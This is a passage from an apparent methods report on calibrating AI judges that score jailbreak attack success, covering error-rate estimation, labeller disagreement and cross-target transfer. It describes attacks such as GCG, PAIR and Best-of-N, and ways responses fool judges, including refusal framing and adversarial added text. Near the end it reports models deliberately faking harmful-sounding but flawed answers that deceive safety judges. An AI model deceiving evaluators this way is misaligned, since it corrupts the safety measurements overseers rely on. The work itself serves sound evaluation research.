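The estimated TPR is 105 / 122.5, or 0.86, and the estimated FPR is 45 / 377.5, or 0.12. Without the weights, the estimates would have been 70 / 75, or 0.93, and 30 / 125, or 0.24, making the judge's miss rate look about half as high and its false alarm rate about twice as high.

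*AI Security Leaderboard* calculates its error rates from raw counts, although FAR.AI balanced part of the sample by the judge's verdict. For the two models with many successful attacks, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the labelled set had 194 flagged and 206 unflagged responses. After the review, 188 of the flagged responses and 58 of the unflagged ones counted as jailbreaks. The published miss rate of 23.6% is 58 out of 246, which is right only if the judge flagged about half of those models' responses in the full run. If it flagged a fifth of them, it missed about 54% of the jailbreaks, given the same labels. This estimate is rough because FAR.AI also spread the sample across subjects and datasets, but the actual miss rate may be considerably higher than the published one.

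When labels carry large weights, a single one can shift the estimate substantially. Bin Safi had volunteers label responses from the same 900-response Gemma set, including only 18 of the 644 that the reference judge had classified as refusals. Each of the 18 represented about 36 responses, so one unexpected jailbreak among them would have raised the estimated success rate by four percentage points. After weighting, the 89 usable labels gave about as much precision as 33 from a simple random sample. The estimated success rate was 28% from the human labels, with a 95% interval from 19% to 41%, and 15% from the reference judge on the same responses. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

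### How many labels are enough

The invented judge's FPR could easily differ from the measured 12%, since another 100 harmless responses would have given another count. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so if A had refused all 500 requests, the judge might have scored anywhere from 35 to 99 of them as successes. For the TPR of 85 out of 100, the interval runs from 77% to 91%.

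The interval narrows with the square root of the number of labels, so halving its width takes four times as many. With 200 harmless responses instead of 100, the interval would be about 8% to 17%. With 48 false positives among 400, it would be about 9% to 16%. These intervals assume that the responses are independent. If several answer the same request, the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes, and the true interval is wider.

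The TPR is harder to measure on a well-defended target, which produces few harmful responses to test the judge on. At a true success rate of 2%, labellers would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. FAR.AI labelled 100 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no jailbreaks. The judge had flagged none of them either, which puts its FPR on that model below about 4%. But with no jailbreaks in the sample, FAR.AI could not estimate the TPR from it. Harmful responses from a weaker target could be used instead only if the judge catches harm equally often on both targets.

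### When the labellers disagree

People agree more often about some sets of jailbreak responses than others. For *GuidedBench*, two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed on 93% of them, but Huang and colleagues warn against treating even such labels as an absolute standard. For *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), groups of three evaluators, who could also answer "uncertain", were unanimous on only 726 of 1,000 responses.

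AI judges tend to make errors on cases where people also disagree. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts were unanimous on 91 of 100 conversations, and the judge matched them on all 91. It matched the majority on seven of the other nine. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a judge that scored each response five times. A human labeller agreed with the judge 79% of the time when its five verdicts were unanimous, but agreement was no better than chance when they were split. The labeller changed 7% of their own labels on a second reading.

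Labellers can agree on most items and still differ widely in strictness. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a model judge labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and all three agreed on 90% of them. But one person labelled 161 pairs (15%) harmful, while the other labelled only 103 (10%). The judge flagged 163, so its precision could be at most 99% against the stricter person's labels and at most 63% against the more lenient person's.

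When harm is rare, a few wrong labels can make a good judge appear to miss many harmful responses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a labeller finds all 50 but also labels 3% of the harmless ones harmful. A perfect judge would flag only the real 50, but the roughly 28 false labels would make its TPR appear to be 64%. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's check. The first labellers called five of its 100 responses jailbreaks, and the judge had missed all five, for an apparent miss rate of 100%. On the blind second reading, the reviewers rejected all five labels.

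More careful reading does not help when the labellers want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute practice session. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. That figure would also be low if the responses were all much alike, but the psychiatrists differed in consistent ways. On the scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The average of 3 matched neither view. Disagreement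 was greatest on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and smallest on those about ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences. It cannot settle which psychiatrist is right, but a red-teaming study has an easier task, because it can write down one rule and measure against that. Narrow questions seem to help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* uses seven specific criteria to evaluate responses to users with psychosis, such as whether the response validates a delusion. Three model judges reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus. The two studies used different kinds of rating, so comparing them does not directly test narrow against broad criteria.

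Some responses will remain ambiguous under any rule. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that a labeller who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still pick one. If people tend to resolve such cases one way and a judge the other, the judge appears to make mistakes even though both answers are reasonable. They suggest letting labellers mark every answer they find reasonable. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the more flexible labels.

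The researchers testing A could use the same idea to report a range for the TPR. Suppose labellers thought either label was reasonable for 10 of the 95 unflagged responses in the "harmless" column. The TPR stays at 0.86 if those 10 count as harmless and falls to 0.67 if they count as harmful.

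## Testing whether error rates carry over to other targets and attacks

The 200 labelled responses in the invented study all came from target A under one attack. Suppose the researchers send the same 500 requests to a second model, target B, and score its responses with the same judge. Labelling another 200 responses would take several hours, so they want to reuse the TPR of 0.85 and the FPR of 0.12 measured on A. They can do so only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on B's responses.

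### What a shared calibration set assumes

Reusing a calibration set assumes that the judge's verdict depends on whether the response is truly harmful, and not also on which target, attack or subject produced it. In symbols:

**P(flag | truth, target, attack, subject) = P(flag | truth)**

Here "truth" is either harmful or harmless. An inaccurate judge can still satisfy the assumption if its error rates are the same everywhere. The assumption can also hold when one target is much safer than another. The judge's precision would then differ between them, but its TPR and FPR could stay the same.

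Suppose both targets have a true success rate of 25%, but B explains at length what a request would involve before declining it, so the judge mistakes more of B's refusals for help. The judge's TPR is still 0.85 on B, but its FPR is 0.22.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful responses | 125 | 125 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 106 | 106 |
| Truly harmless responses | 375 | 375 |
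| Harmless responses flagged | 45 | 83 |
| Expected ASR | 30% | 38% |

B looks easier to attack than A, although the two are equally safe. B could be much safer and still look worse, because its expected ASR stays above A's until its true rate falls below about 13%. Testing more requests would only make the false difference look more certain.

Checking the judge's accuracy or Youden's J on each target would not necessarily reveal the problem. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge has the same accuracy and the same J (0.60) on two equally safe systems, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This 14-point gap is the difference between the judge's false positive rates on the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and jailbreak, which they find that studies rarely do.

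*ATTCK-R* (2026), which proposes an attack spread over many turns of conversation, follows the more usual practice. Two doctoral students labelled conversations from a sample of 300, drawn from eight pairings of attacker and target. The paper gives a single FPR of about 0.12 and a single miss rate of about 0.15, derives an error margin of about 2.5 points, and notes that all its reported gaps are larger than this margin. The invented judge has the same error rates on A. By the formula, a judge with these error rates is off by less than 2.5 points on average only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 5%, it would be off by almost 11 points.

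The sample is also too small to test the assumption. Each pairing has fewer than 40 conversations on average. If 18 of those were harmless and the judge flagged two, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from 3% to 33%.

### What makes a judge's error rates change

Models refuse in different ways, and a judge may handle some of them badly. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a remark by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that Claude 2.1 gave a distinctive kind of safe response, which their text rule and GPT-4 judge both often counted as successful attacks. Such false positives were rare on other models. In a more recent audit, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the open classifier Qwen3Guard also labelled many responses as compliance that people had labelled as refusals, and rarely did the reverse. The labelling instructions counted a response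 as a refusal if it kept the frame of the request without its content, such as a story with the requested characters but none of the requested instructions. The researchers added that rule after their first audit, so part of the disagreement depends on a late choice. A target that often responded this way would still have a higher ASR than one that refused plainly.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how writing style alone affects AI judges' verdicts. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, from a public collection with three human labels for each response. Another language model rewrote every response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels of the rewrites matched the old ones on at least 99% of responses, so any change in the judges' verdicts came from the style. The table converts the published rates into counts.

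| Judge | Missed, original (of 50 harmful) | Missed, bullets | Missed, news | Missed, story | False flags, original (of 50 harmless) | False flags, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same responses appear in both versions and the judges ran at a temperature of zero. The changes for Llama Guard were one to three responses and could easily be due to chance. Reformatting the responses as bulleted lists made almost no difference to any judge's results.

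These shifts would distort comparisons between targets. If two targets each had a true ASR of 25% and one of them answered in stories, the HarmBench classifier would give an expected ASR of about 27% for that target and 39% for the other. Llama Guard would give 38% and 33%, ranking them in the opposite order. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction, so the same problem can arise when researchers compare attacks on a single target.

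Error rates can also differ between two collections of ordinary jailbreak responses. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in the original set here, but 2.6% in Gao's test, which used the responses built to validate the classifier.

Length has a similar effect. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a study of judges that score the general quality of answers, notes that judges often favour longer responses whatever their quality. Taking length into account when converting the judge's scores raised the share of model pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini also overrated its own code by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after calibration, so a model may be a poor judge of its own output. *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, covers four judges and four benchmarks, including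 ones on safety and misuse. None of the judges was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting, wording or length could cause errors.

Some attacks produce garbled or absurd responses. In an example from Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), a chatbot received a request for help with hate mail, followed by an adversarial string, and recommended invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges called the answer harmful, but a person did not. Attacks that add meaningless strings to a request may produce more answers like this, and so more false positives, than attacks written in plain English. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises the same concern about a defence called Circuit Breakers. This defence trains a model to produce nonsense instead of unsafe content, so a judge that flags nonsense as harmful will underrate it.

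The share of harm the judge missed also varied by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. Both figures are rough, because the labelled set had only 246 jailbreaks across five subjects, an average of about 50 each. The difference could still affect the headline result, because FAR.AI calls an attack universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one subject. If the judge missed a third of biology jailbreaks at random, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. FAR.AI still found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the judge's misses were probably concentrated in certain attacks or kinds of response.

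Even requests on the same list can have different error rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models how success grows with repeated attempts, added a single false positive rate for all requests to its equations, but this didn't fit the 20 hardest requests, where almost all the apparent jailbreaks were false. The judge had a separate false positive rate for each of those requests, at about 1.4% of responses.

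### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest test of whether judges stay accurate across these differences. The researchers, led by Leo Schwinn's group at the Technical University of Munich, drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B.

The study used five attacks. The simplest sends the plain request repeatedly. GCG searches for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same with feedback from a judge. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after each failure. Best-of-N makes random changes to the spelling and tries up to 10,000 times. Attacks that use a judge's feedback or very many attempts can also select for responses that the judge scores incorrectly.

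The team labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 responses itself and paid workers on Labelbox, an annotation platform, to label the other 4,272. The workers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. When the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a response was harmful. The criterion was willingness to comply, as in HarmBench. Labellers scored each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

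The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of target and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average, and accuracy also varied with the attack and the subject.

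A judge can perform badly because its threshold for flagging responses is too high or too low. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a judge that always ranks the pair correctly and 0.5 for one that ranks at random. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no threshold would have made it accurate on these responses.

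The paper concludes that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations. That conclusion is too broad because of how the team chose which responses to label. A fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, first scored all the targets' responses, and people labelled only those it scored as harmful. The team filtered them because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But the filter removed nearly all the easy cases, which make up most of an ordinary study.

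Suppose a study filters 1,000 responses, 250 of them harmful, using a judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.12. A second judge has nearly the same error rates and tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

| | Harmful | Flagged by second judge | Harmless | Flagged by second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 212 | 200 | 90 | 72 |
| Not flagged by the filter | 38 | 10 | 660 | 18 |
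| All responses | 250 | 210 | 750 | 90 |

Over all 1,000 responses, the second judge has a TPR of 0.84, an FPR of 0.12 and an accuracy of 87%. In an audit of only the first row, it would catch 94% of the harmful responses but clear just 20% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 57%. An audit of this kind can therefore make a fairly good judge look little better than chance. The AUROC would also be lower, because the filter removes the responses that both judges can easily separate into harmful and harmless.

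The audit still provides strong evidence that judges share false positives. If the second judge's mistakes were independent of the filter's, its accuracy in the first row would have been about 86%. This suggests that a second judge used to check the first will often confirm a false success. But the audit can't show how much harm judges miss, because people never saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe.

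Two percentages in the preprint also appear to be swapped. It describes the labelled set as 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total, 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper reports that the number of responses falls with each step up the five-point scale. If so, the top three steps, which count as harmful, could hold at most 60% of the responses, not 78%. The abstract of the version of *A Coin Flip for Safety* presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same total but not the split.

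By the corrected percentages, people rejected nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags. This is less alarming than it sounds because most attempts in these attacks fail, and even the invented judge's precision fell to 27% when only 5% of responses were harmful.

The differences between conditions are less certain than the overall result. There are 20 combinations of target and attack, so each has an average of about 137 responses in the main comparison. With that many responses, the difference between 45% and 58% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and those two figures were picked from many as an illustration. StrongREJECT may also have filtered the four targets' responses differently, leaving some targets with harder cases than others. The audit makes it plausible that error rates depend on the combination of target and attack, but it did not measure a TPR and FPR for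 any combination.

### Agreement between judges

If human labels are expensive, it is tempting to trust verdicts on which several judges agree. The Coin Flip researchers tested this using a concordance score. If a fraction p of the judges flag a response, the score is:

**1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged this score over the responses to each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Higher agreement did not reliably mean higher accuracy, and on several requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' own scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

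ReliableBench, one of two datasets the team built from these results, consists of the 41 requests out of 100 that the judges handled best. Restricting the evaluation to these raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text of *A Coin Flip for Safety* or 53% according to a caption. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. An ASR measured on ReliableBench would also be weak evidence about the other 59 requests, and subtle harms such as propaganda may be the ones that judges find hardest.

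JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. To see whether difficulty carries over from one judge to another, the researchers selected responses using three judges and tested the fourth. On responses that the other three all got wrong, the judges that had scored 51% to 59% overall scored only 17% to 30%, much worse than guessing. Some of these responses may be mislabeled, since a wrong human label makes correct judges look mistaken and the response more likely to be selected. JudgeStressTest is a useful challenge for a new judge, but accuracy on it can't serve as an estimate of the error rate in an ordinary study, because the researchers chose difficult responses.

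### Cases in which judges did well

Judges have performed much better under attack in other checks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two judges on 100 responses, each labelled by three people. The majority label was "harmful" for 49. GPT-4 matched the majority label on 96% of responses, with a kappa of 0.92, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. The 95% interval for GPT-4's agreement is about 90% to 98%, so the small sample cannot explain the difference from the Coin Flip results.

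Two other differences probably can. First, the labellers were almost unanimous, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.97, so these responses were mostly clear cases, while the Coin Flip filter had left mostly unclear ones. Second, the judges were different. Coin Flip excluded proprietary models, partly because providers kept suspending the team's accounts for submitting harmful text, so its results do not cover judges like GPT-4. But the 96% is a single figure for the whole sample. Anyone comparing several targets would still need to know whether the four errors came mainly from one of them.

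*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) used a sample better suited to that question. Five people provided 2,100 labels for 600 responses, which the researchers had spread across models, subjects and types of prompt. The paper reports strong agreement between these people and a panel of three open judges. Such a sample lets researchers calculate error rates for each model or subject, although dividing 600 responses into many groups leaves only a few dozen in each.

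Rankings of models can stay similar even when their scores change. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword rule with GPT-4o-mini on 493 requests to each of 79 models. The keyword rule gave higher success rates, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the same order). This is good evidence that the broad ranking did not depend on which of the two judges was used, but weaker evidence that the ranking was correct, since both judges could overrate the same models. Models close together in the ranking may also have swapped places. In the running example, an FPR gap of 10 points can put two targets in the wrong order if their true rates are 25% and 15%, but not if they are 60% and 10%.

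In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, used as judges, gave very similar attack success rates for responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison had no human labels. Two judges can reach the same total by flagging different responses, so similar success rates are weaker evidence of agreement than matching verdicts on individual responses.

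Sometimes a pattern carries over even though the exact numbers do not. *Escaping Alignment* found that curves of the same mathematical form described how jailbreak success varied across requests under every judge it tested, but their position and width changed with the judge. The results support a claim about the form of the curves more strongly than a claim about a particular model's attack success rate.

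### The transfer test

Researchers can test the assumption by labelling a few responses from each new target. Landesberg and Narayan developed a formal version of this test for judges that give a numerical score. They use one model's responses to fit a function that predicts a more trusted source's label from the judge's score. They then label 50 to 200 responses from the next model and subtract each predicted label from the real one. If the average difference is zero, within sampling error, the function still gives the right average for that model. If not, they refit it with the new model's labels or decline to report an absolute score.

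They tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The starting model was Llama 3.3 70B. The conversion stayed accurate for a second run of the same model, for the same model with a different system prompt and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers, and the calibrated judge overrated those answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version's score was unusable, but it still correctly ranked last.

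Calibration transferred successfully in this case, including across a change of model size. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, and the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, so the result shows that one OpenAI model could predict another's scores. The labels also measured the quality of ordinary answers, so the result doesn't show whether calibration carries over as well between jailbroken models.

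The test has two weaknesses for a study that reports an ASR. First, it checks only the average, so opposite changes can cancel out. At a true rate of 25%, a 5-point rise in the FPR would offset a 15-point fall in the TPR, and the total would stay correct only until a new safeguard changed the true rate. Second, the conversion depends on the mix of responses used to fit it. In a separate experiment on preferences between answers, where the true share was about 51%, Landesberg and Narayan's estimates were 0.14 too low when calibrated on a set with a share of 30%, and 0.14 too high with a share of 70%. A method based on the TPR and FPR stayed within 0.007 on average. Red-teaming targets often have very different success rates, so comparing the two error rates directly is better.

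### Running the test on red-teaming results

A quick first step is to have a model rewrite some labelled responses in the style of the new target or attack, as Eiras and colleagues did, and check that the human labels still apply. If the judge's verdicts change, the error rates probably won't carry over. Even if they don't change, the new target may differ in some other way, so real responses need labelling too.

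Those responses should come from both the flagged and the unflagged ones for each target and attack, with weights to undo the uneven sampling. For two independent samples without weights, the margin of error on the difference between two false positive rates is:

**(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harmless responses labelled. The same formula works for the TPR, using harmful responses.

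Suppose the judge flags 12 of 100 harmless responses from A and 22 of 100 from B. The difference is 10 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 20. The researchers could not confidently conclude that the error rates differ, even though in this example they differ enough to create a false gap of 7.5 points between the ASRs. With 200 harmless responses from each target and the same rates, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points. They would need about 220 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

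A test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak support for sharing a calibration set. The researchers should first decide how large a distortion they can accept and then check whether the interval rules out anything larger. The distortion in the difference between two ASRs, for targets with the same true rate, is:

**(difference in TPR × true rate) + (difference in FPR × (1 − true rate))**

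If the researchers can accept an error of 3 points at a true rate of 25%, and the TPRs are equal, the FPRs must agree to within 4 points. Showing this takes about 500 responses labeled harmless per target, even if the two measured rates are identical. Giving each target its own calibration set will often take less work than showing that the error rates match.

The labeling work grows quickly with the number of targets and attacks. Three targets and four attacks make 12 combinations, and 200 labels for each would take about 30 hours at the pace Bin Safi told volunteers to expect. If the researchers don't have that much time, they should start with the combinations on which their main claim depends. Pooling all four attacks for each target needs fewer labels, but the pooled error rates apply only to that mixture of attacks. Running many tests also produces false alarms. If all the error rates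 were equal, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 46% chance of finding at least one difference. Landesberg and Narayan guard against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

When the error rates differ, the researchers can recalibrate B's score using B's own labels. In the running example, this would give a true rate of about 25% for both targets. Correcting B's score with A's error rates would give about 35% for B, making the comparison worse.

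If B is very well defended, recalibrating the judge on it may be impossible, because the TPR would have to come from another target. If A's true rate is 25% and B's measured ASR is barely above the judge's FPR on B, B is probably safer even if the judge's TPR on B is only half its TPR on A. If a plausible TPR for B would change the ranking, the researchers should report the two scores without ranking the targets.

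## When responses mislead the judge

An automated attack often keeps prompting the target until the judge flags a response as harmful. If the target rarely complies, the flagged response may well be a refusal or nonsense that the judge misread. The search therefore finds the judge's mistakes as well as successful attacks, and a longer search finds more of these mistakes. Judges also make the opposite mistake, passing a harmful response as safe because harmless text surrounds the harmful part.

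### False successes from repeated sampling

Suppose a target refuses a request every time, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its refusals. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is:

**1 − (1 − FPR)^K**

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%, the chance that it wrongly marks at least one response as a success is 39% with 100 responses and 86% with 392. The formula is the same as for best-of-many success rates, with the judge's FPR in place of the target's rate of compliance. For the hypothetical judge with an FPR of 12%, the chance reaches 47% after five responses. If target A refused everything and the researchers allowed five attempts per request, they would report about 236 successes out of 500 requests.

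Real errors tend to cluster, because a judge that misreads one refusal will probably misread similar refusals of the same request. Suppose the judge flags 5% of the harmless responses to a tenth of the requests, and none of the others. Its average FPR is still 0.5%, but after 100 responses per request, only about 10% of the requests have a false success. In the extreme case, the judge is always wrong about one request in 200 and never about the rest, so the share of requests with a false success stays at 0.5% however long the search runs. To predict how many false successes a best-of-many study will contain, researchers therefore need to know how the errors are spread over the requests as well as the average FPR.

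False flags can outnumber real successes when successes are rare. If one response in 1,000 is truly harmful, a judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 0.5% flags about six responses per 1,000, and five of those are false. A search that stops at the first flag would usually stop at a harmless response.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case where this probably changed a ranking. On Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four targets, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared when one flagged response counted as a success. When the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack, Best-of-N came last. The adjustment is rough, since a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. The result is good reason to distrust the original ranking, but it doesn't prove that Best-of-N is the weakest attack. Its low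 precision also doesn't mean that its responses were unusually deceptive, since any attack that seldom succeeds will have low precision.

### Attacks that use the judge's score

Best-of-N makes random changes, so the judge's verdict on one attempt doesn't affect the next. Other attacks, such as PAIR, feed the judge's score back into the search and keep whatever raises it. The score may rise because the responses are becoming more harmful or because they are getting better at misleading the judge. In the second case, the FPR rises during the search, and an FPR measured on ordinary refusals will be too low.

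Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, found signs of this in their own system. Their search fills a grid with attack prompts, one for each combination of harm category and attack style. A language model alters an existing prompt, the target answers the new version, and the new prompt replaces the old one if its response is more unsafe. The team tried comparing responses by their Llama Guard scores and by asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which was more unsafe. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the search that used Llama Guard's scores had the higher ASR according to Llama Guard, but the lower ASR according to GPT-4, which neither search used.

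GPT-4 agreed with human labellers on 81% of 100 responses from the same project and Llama Guard on 78%, so GPT-4 was not clearly the better judge. But if the score-driven search had produced more harmful responses, both judges' scores should have shown it. The researchers' later account, in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), likewise describes an early version that fooled its evaluator instead of the target, and credits the comparison format with being harder to fool. That may be right, but the two searches also used different models as judges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

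Coin Flip looked for the same effect by following several attacks step by step. Human ratings of the responses' harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, which counts against the simple explanation that attacks get steadily better at fooling judges. Neither result is strong evidence about the attacks as a whole, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. An attack could go from 5 flagged responses per 1,000 to 500 without changing the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful.

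### Harmful answers in harmless framing

Gao tested the opposite error. He took responses that both the human labellers and the judge had called harmful, left the harmful text unchanged and added harmless text around it. He used four kinds of framing, including an opening refusal and a fictional setting. The table shows how often the judge changed its verdict to harmless. The number of responses for the classifier is calculated from its recall.

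| Judge | Responses tested | Changed by at least one framing | Changed by an opening refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 175 | 57% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 47 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 16 | 100% | 88% |

Two people then read 80 of the responses whose verdicts had changed and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. When a search guided by the classifier's own probabilities chose the framing, only 1 of 15 verdicts changed (6.7%), although with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as 30%.

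All three judges were small models with an untuned prompt, so these results don't show that prompted judges in general are this fragile. In a similar test, Mazeika and colleagues had an uncensored model open with a refusal and then comply. GPT-4 judged 89% of these responses correctly and the HarmBench classifier 96%, but Llama Guard only 51%. The HarmBench team had used this test to check its classifier during development, which may be why the classifier did so well in Gao's test.

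A judge that resists one kind of alteration may still be vulnerable to another. Eiras and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a judge instead of the target could get all of a model's responses classified as safe. The HarmBench classifier barely reacted to Gao's framing, but Gao used its published weights to compute added text that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. An ordinary target is unlikely to produce such text by accident, but an automated search might find it.

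Apologies also affect judges that compare two responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points out of 100. Eight other judges also preferred it, by 39 points or more. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

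This test exaggerates the practical effect because identical responses give a judge nothing else to go on. When the researchers added apologies to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's, the win rate shifted by at most 15 points, which is still more than the gap between many models. Agreement with human labels did not reliably predict which judges would resist the effect, so judges need a separate test for it even if they score well on a calibration set. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

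In a study that reports an ASR, a change in how a model words its answers can look like a change in safety. Suppose A has a true rate of 25%, and a new safeguard makes half of its harmful answers open with a refusal but leaves the help they give unchanged. If the judge then misses 39% of the answers it would otherwise have caught in that half, the expected ASR falls from 30% to 26%.

### Useless answers that look harmful

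A target can also mislead the judge by pretending to comply. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) describe answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate flaws, such as instructions for making chemicals that don't exist. They gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking an answer. Many models often chose to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did, and models from the same family sometimes differed sharply.

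The team then instructed the models to fake answers and scored the results with eight judges. The fakes fooled all of them, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. StrongREJECT failed even with GPT-5-mini as the rater, although its scoring is meant to distinguish a willing answer from a good one. Llama Guard did best, but the team attributes this to its tendency to miss harm of any kind.

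Whether these verdicts are errors depends on the study's criterion. If success means useful help, every flag on a fake answer is a false positive. Under the HarmBench criterion, which counts any clear attempt to comply, a labeller who sees only the text would probably count a fake answer as a success, and the judge's flag would match that label. But the model was avoiding the task, so the ASR would overstate its willingness to help. If the criterion is whether the model openly refused, the flag is correct.

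Human labels may not expose the problem, because labelers without the right expertise can't tell a working recipe from a plausible fake. The judge's scores would then match the labels in the calibration set even though both were wrong.

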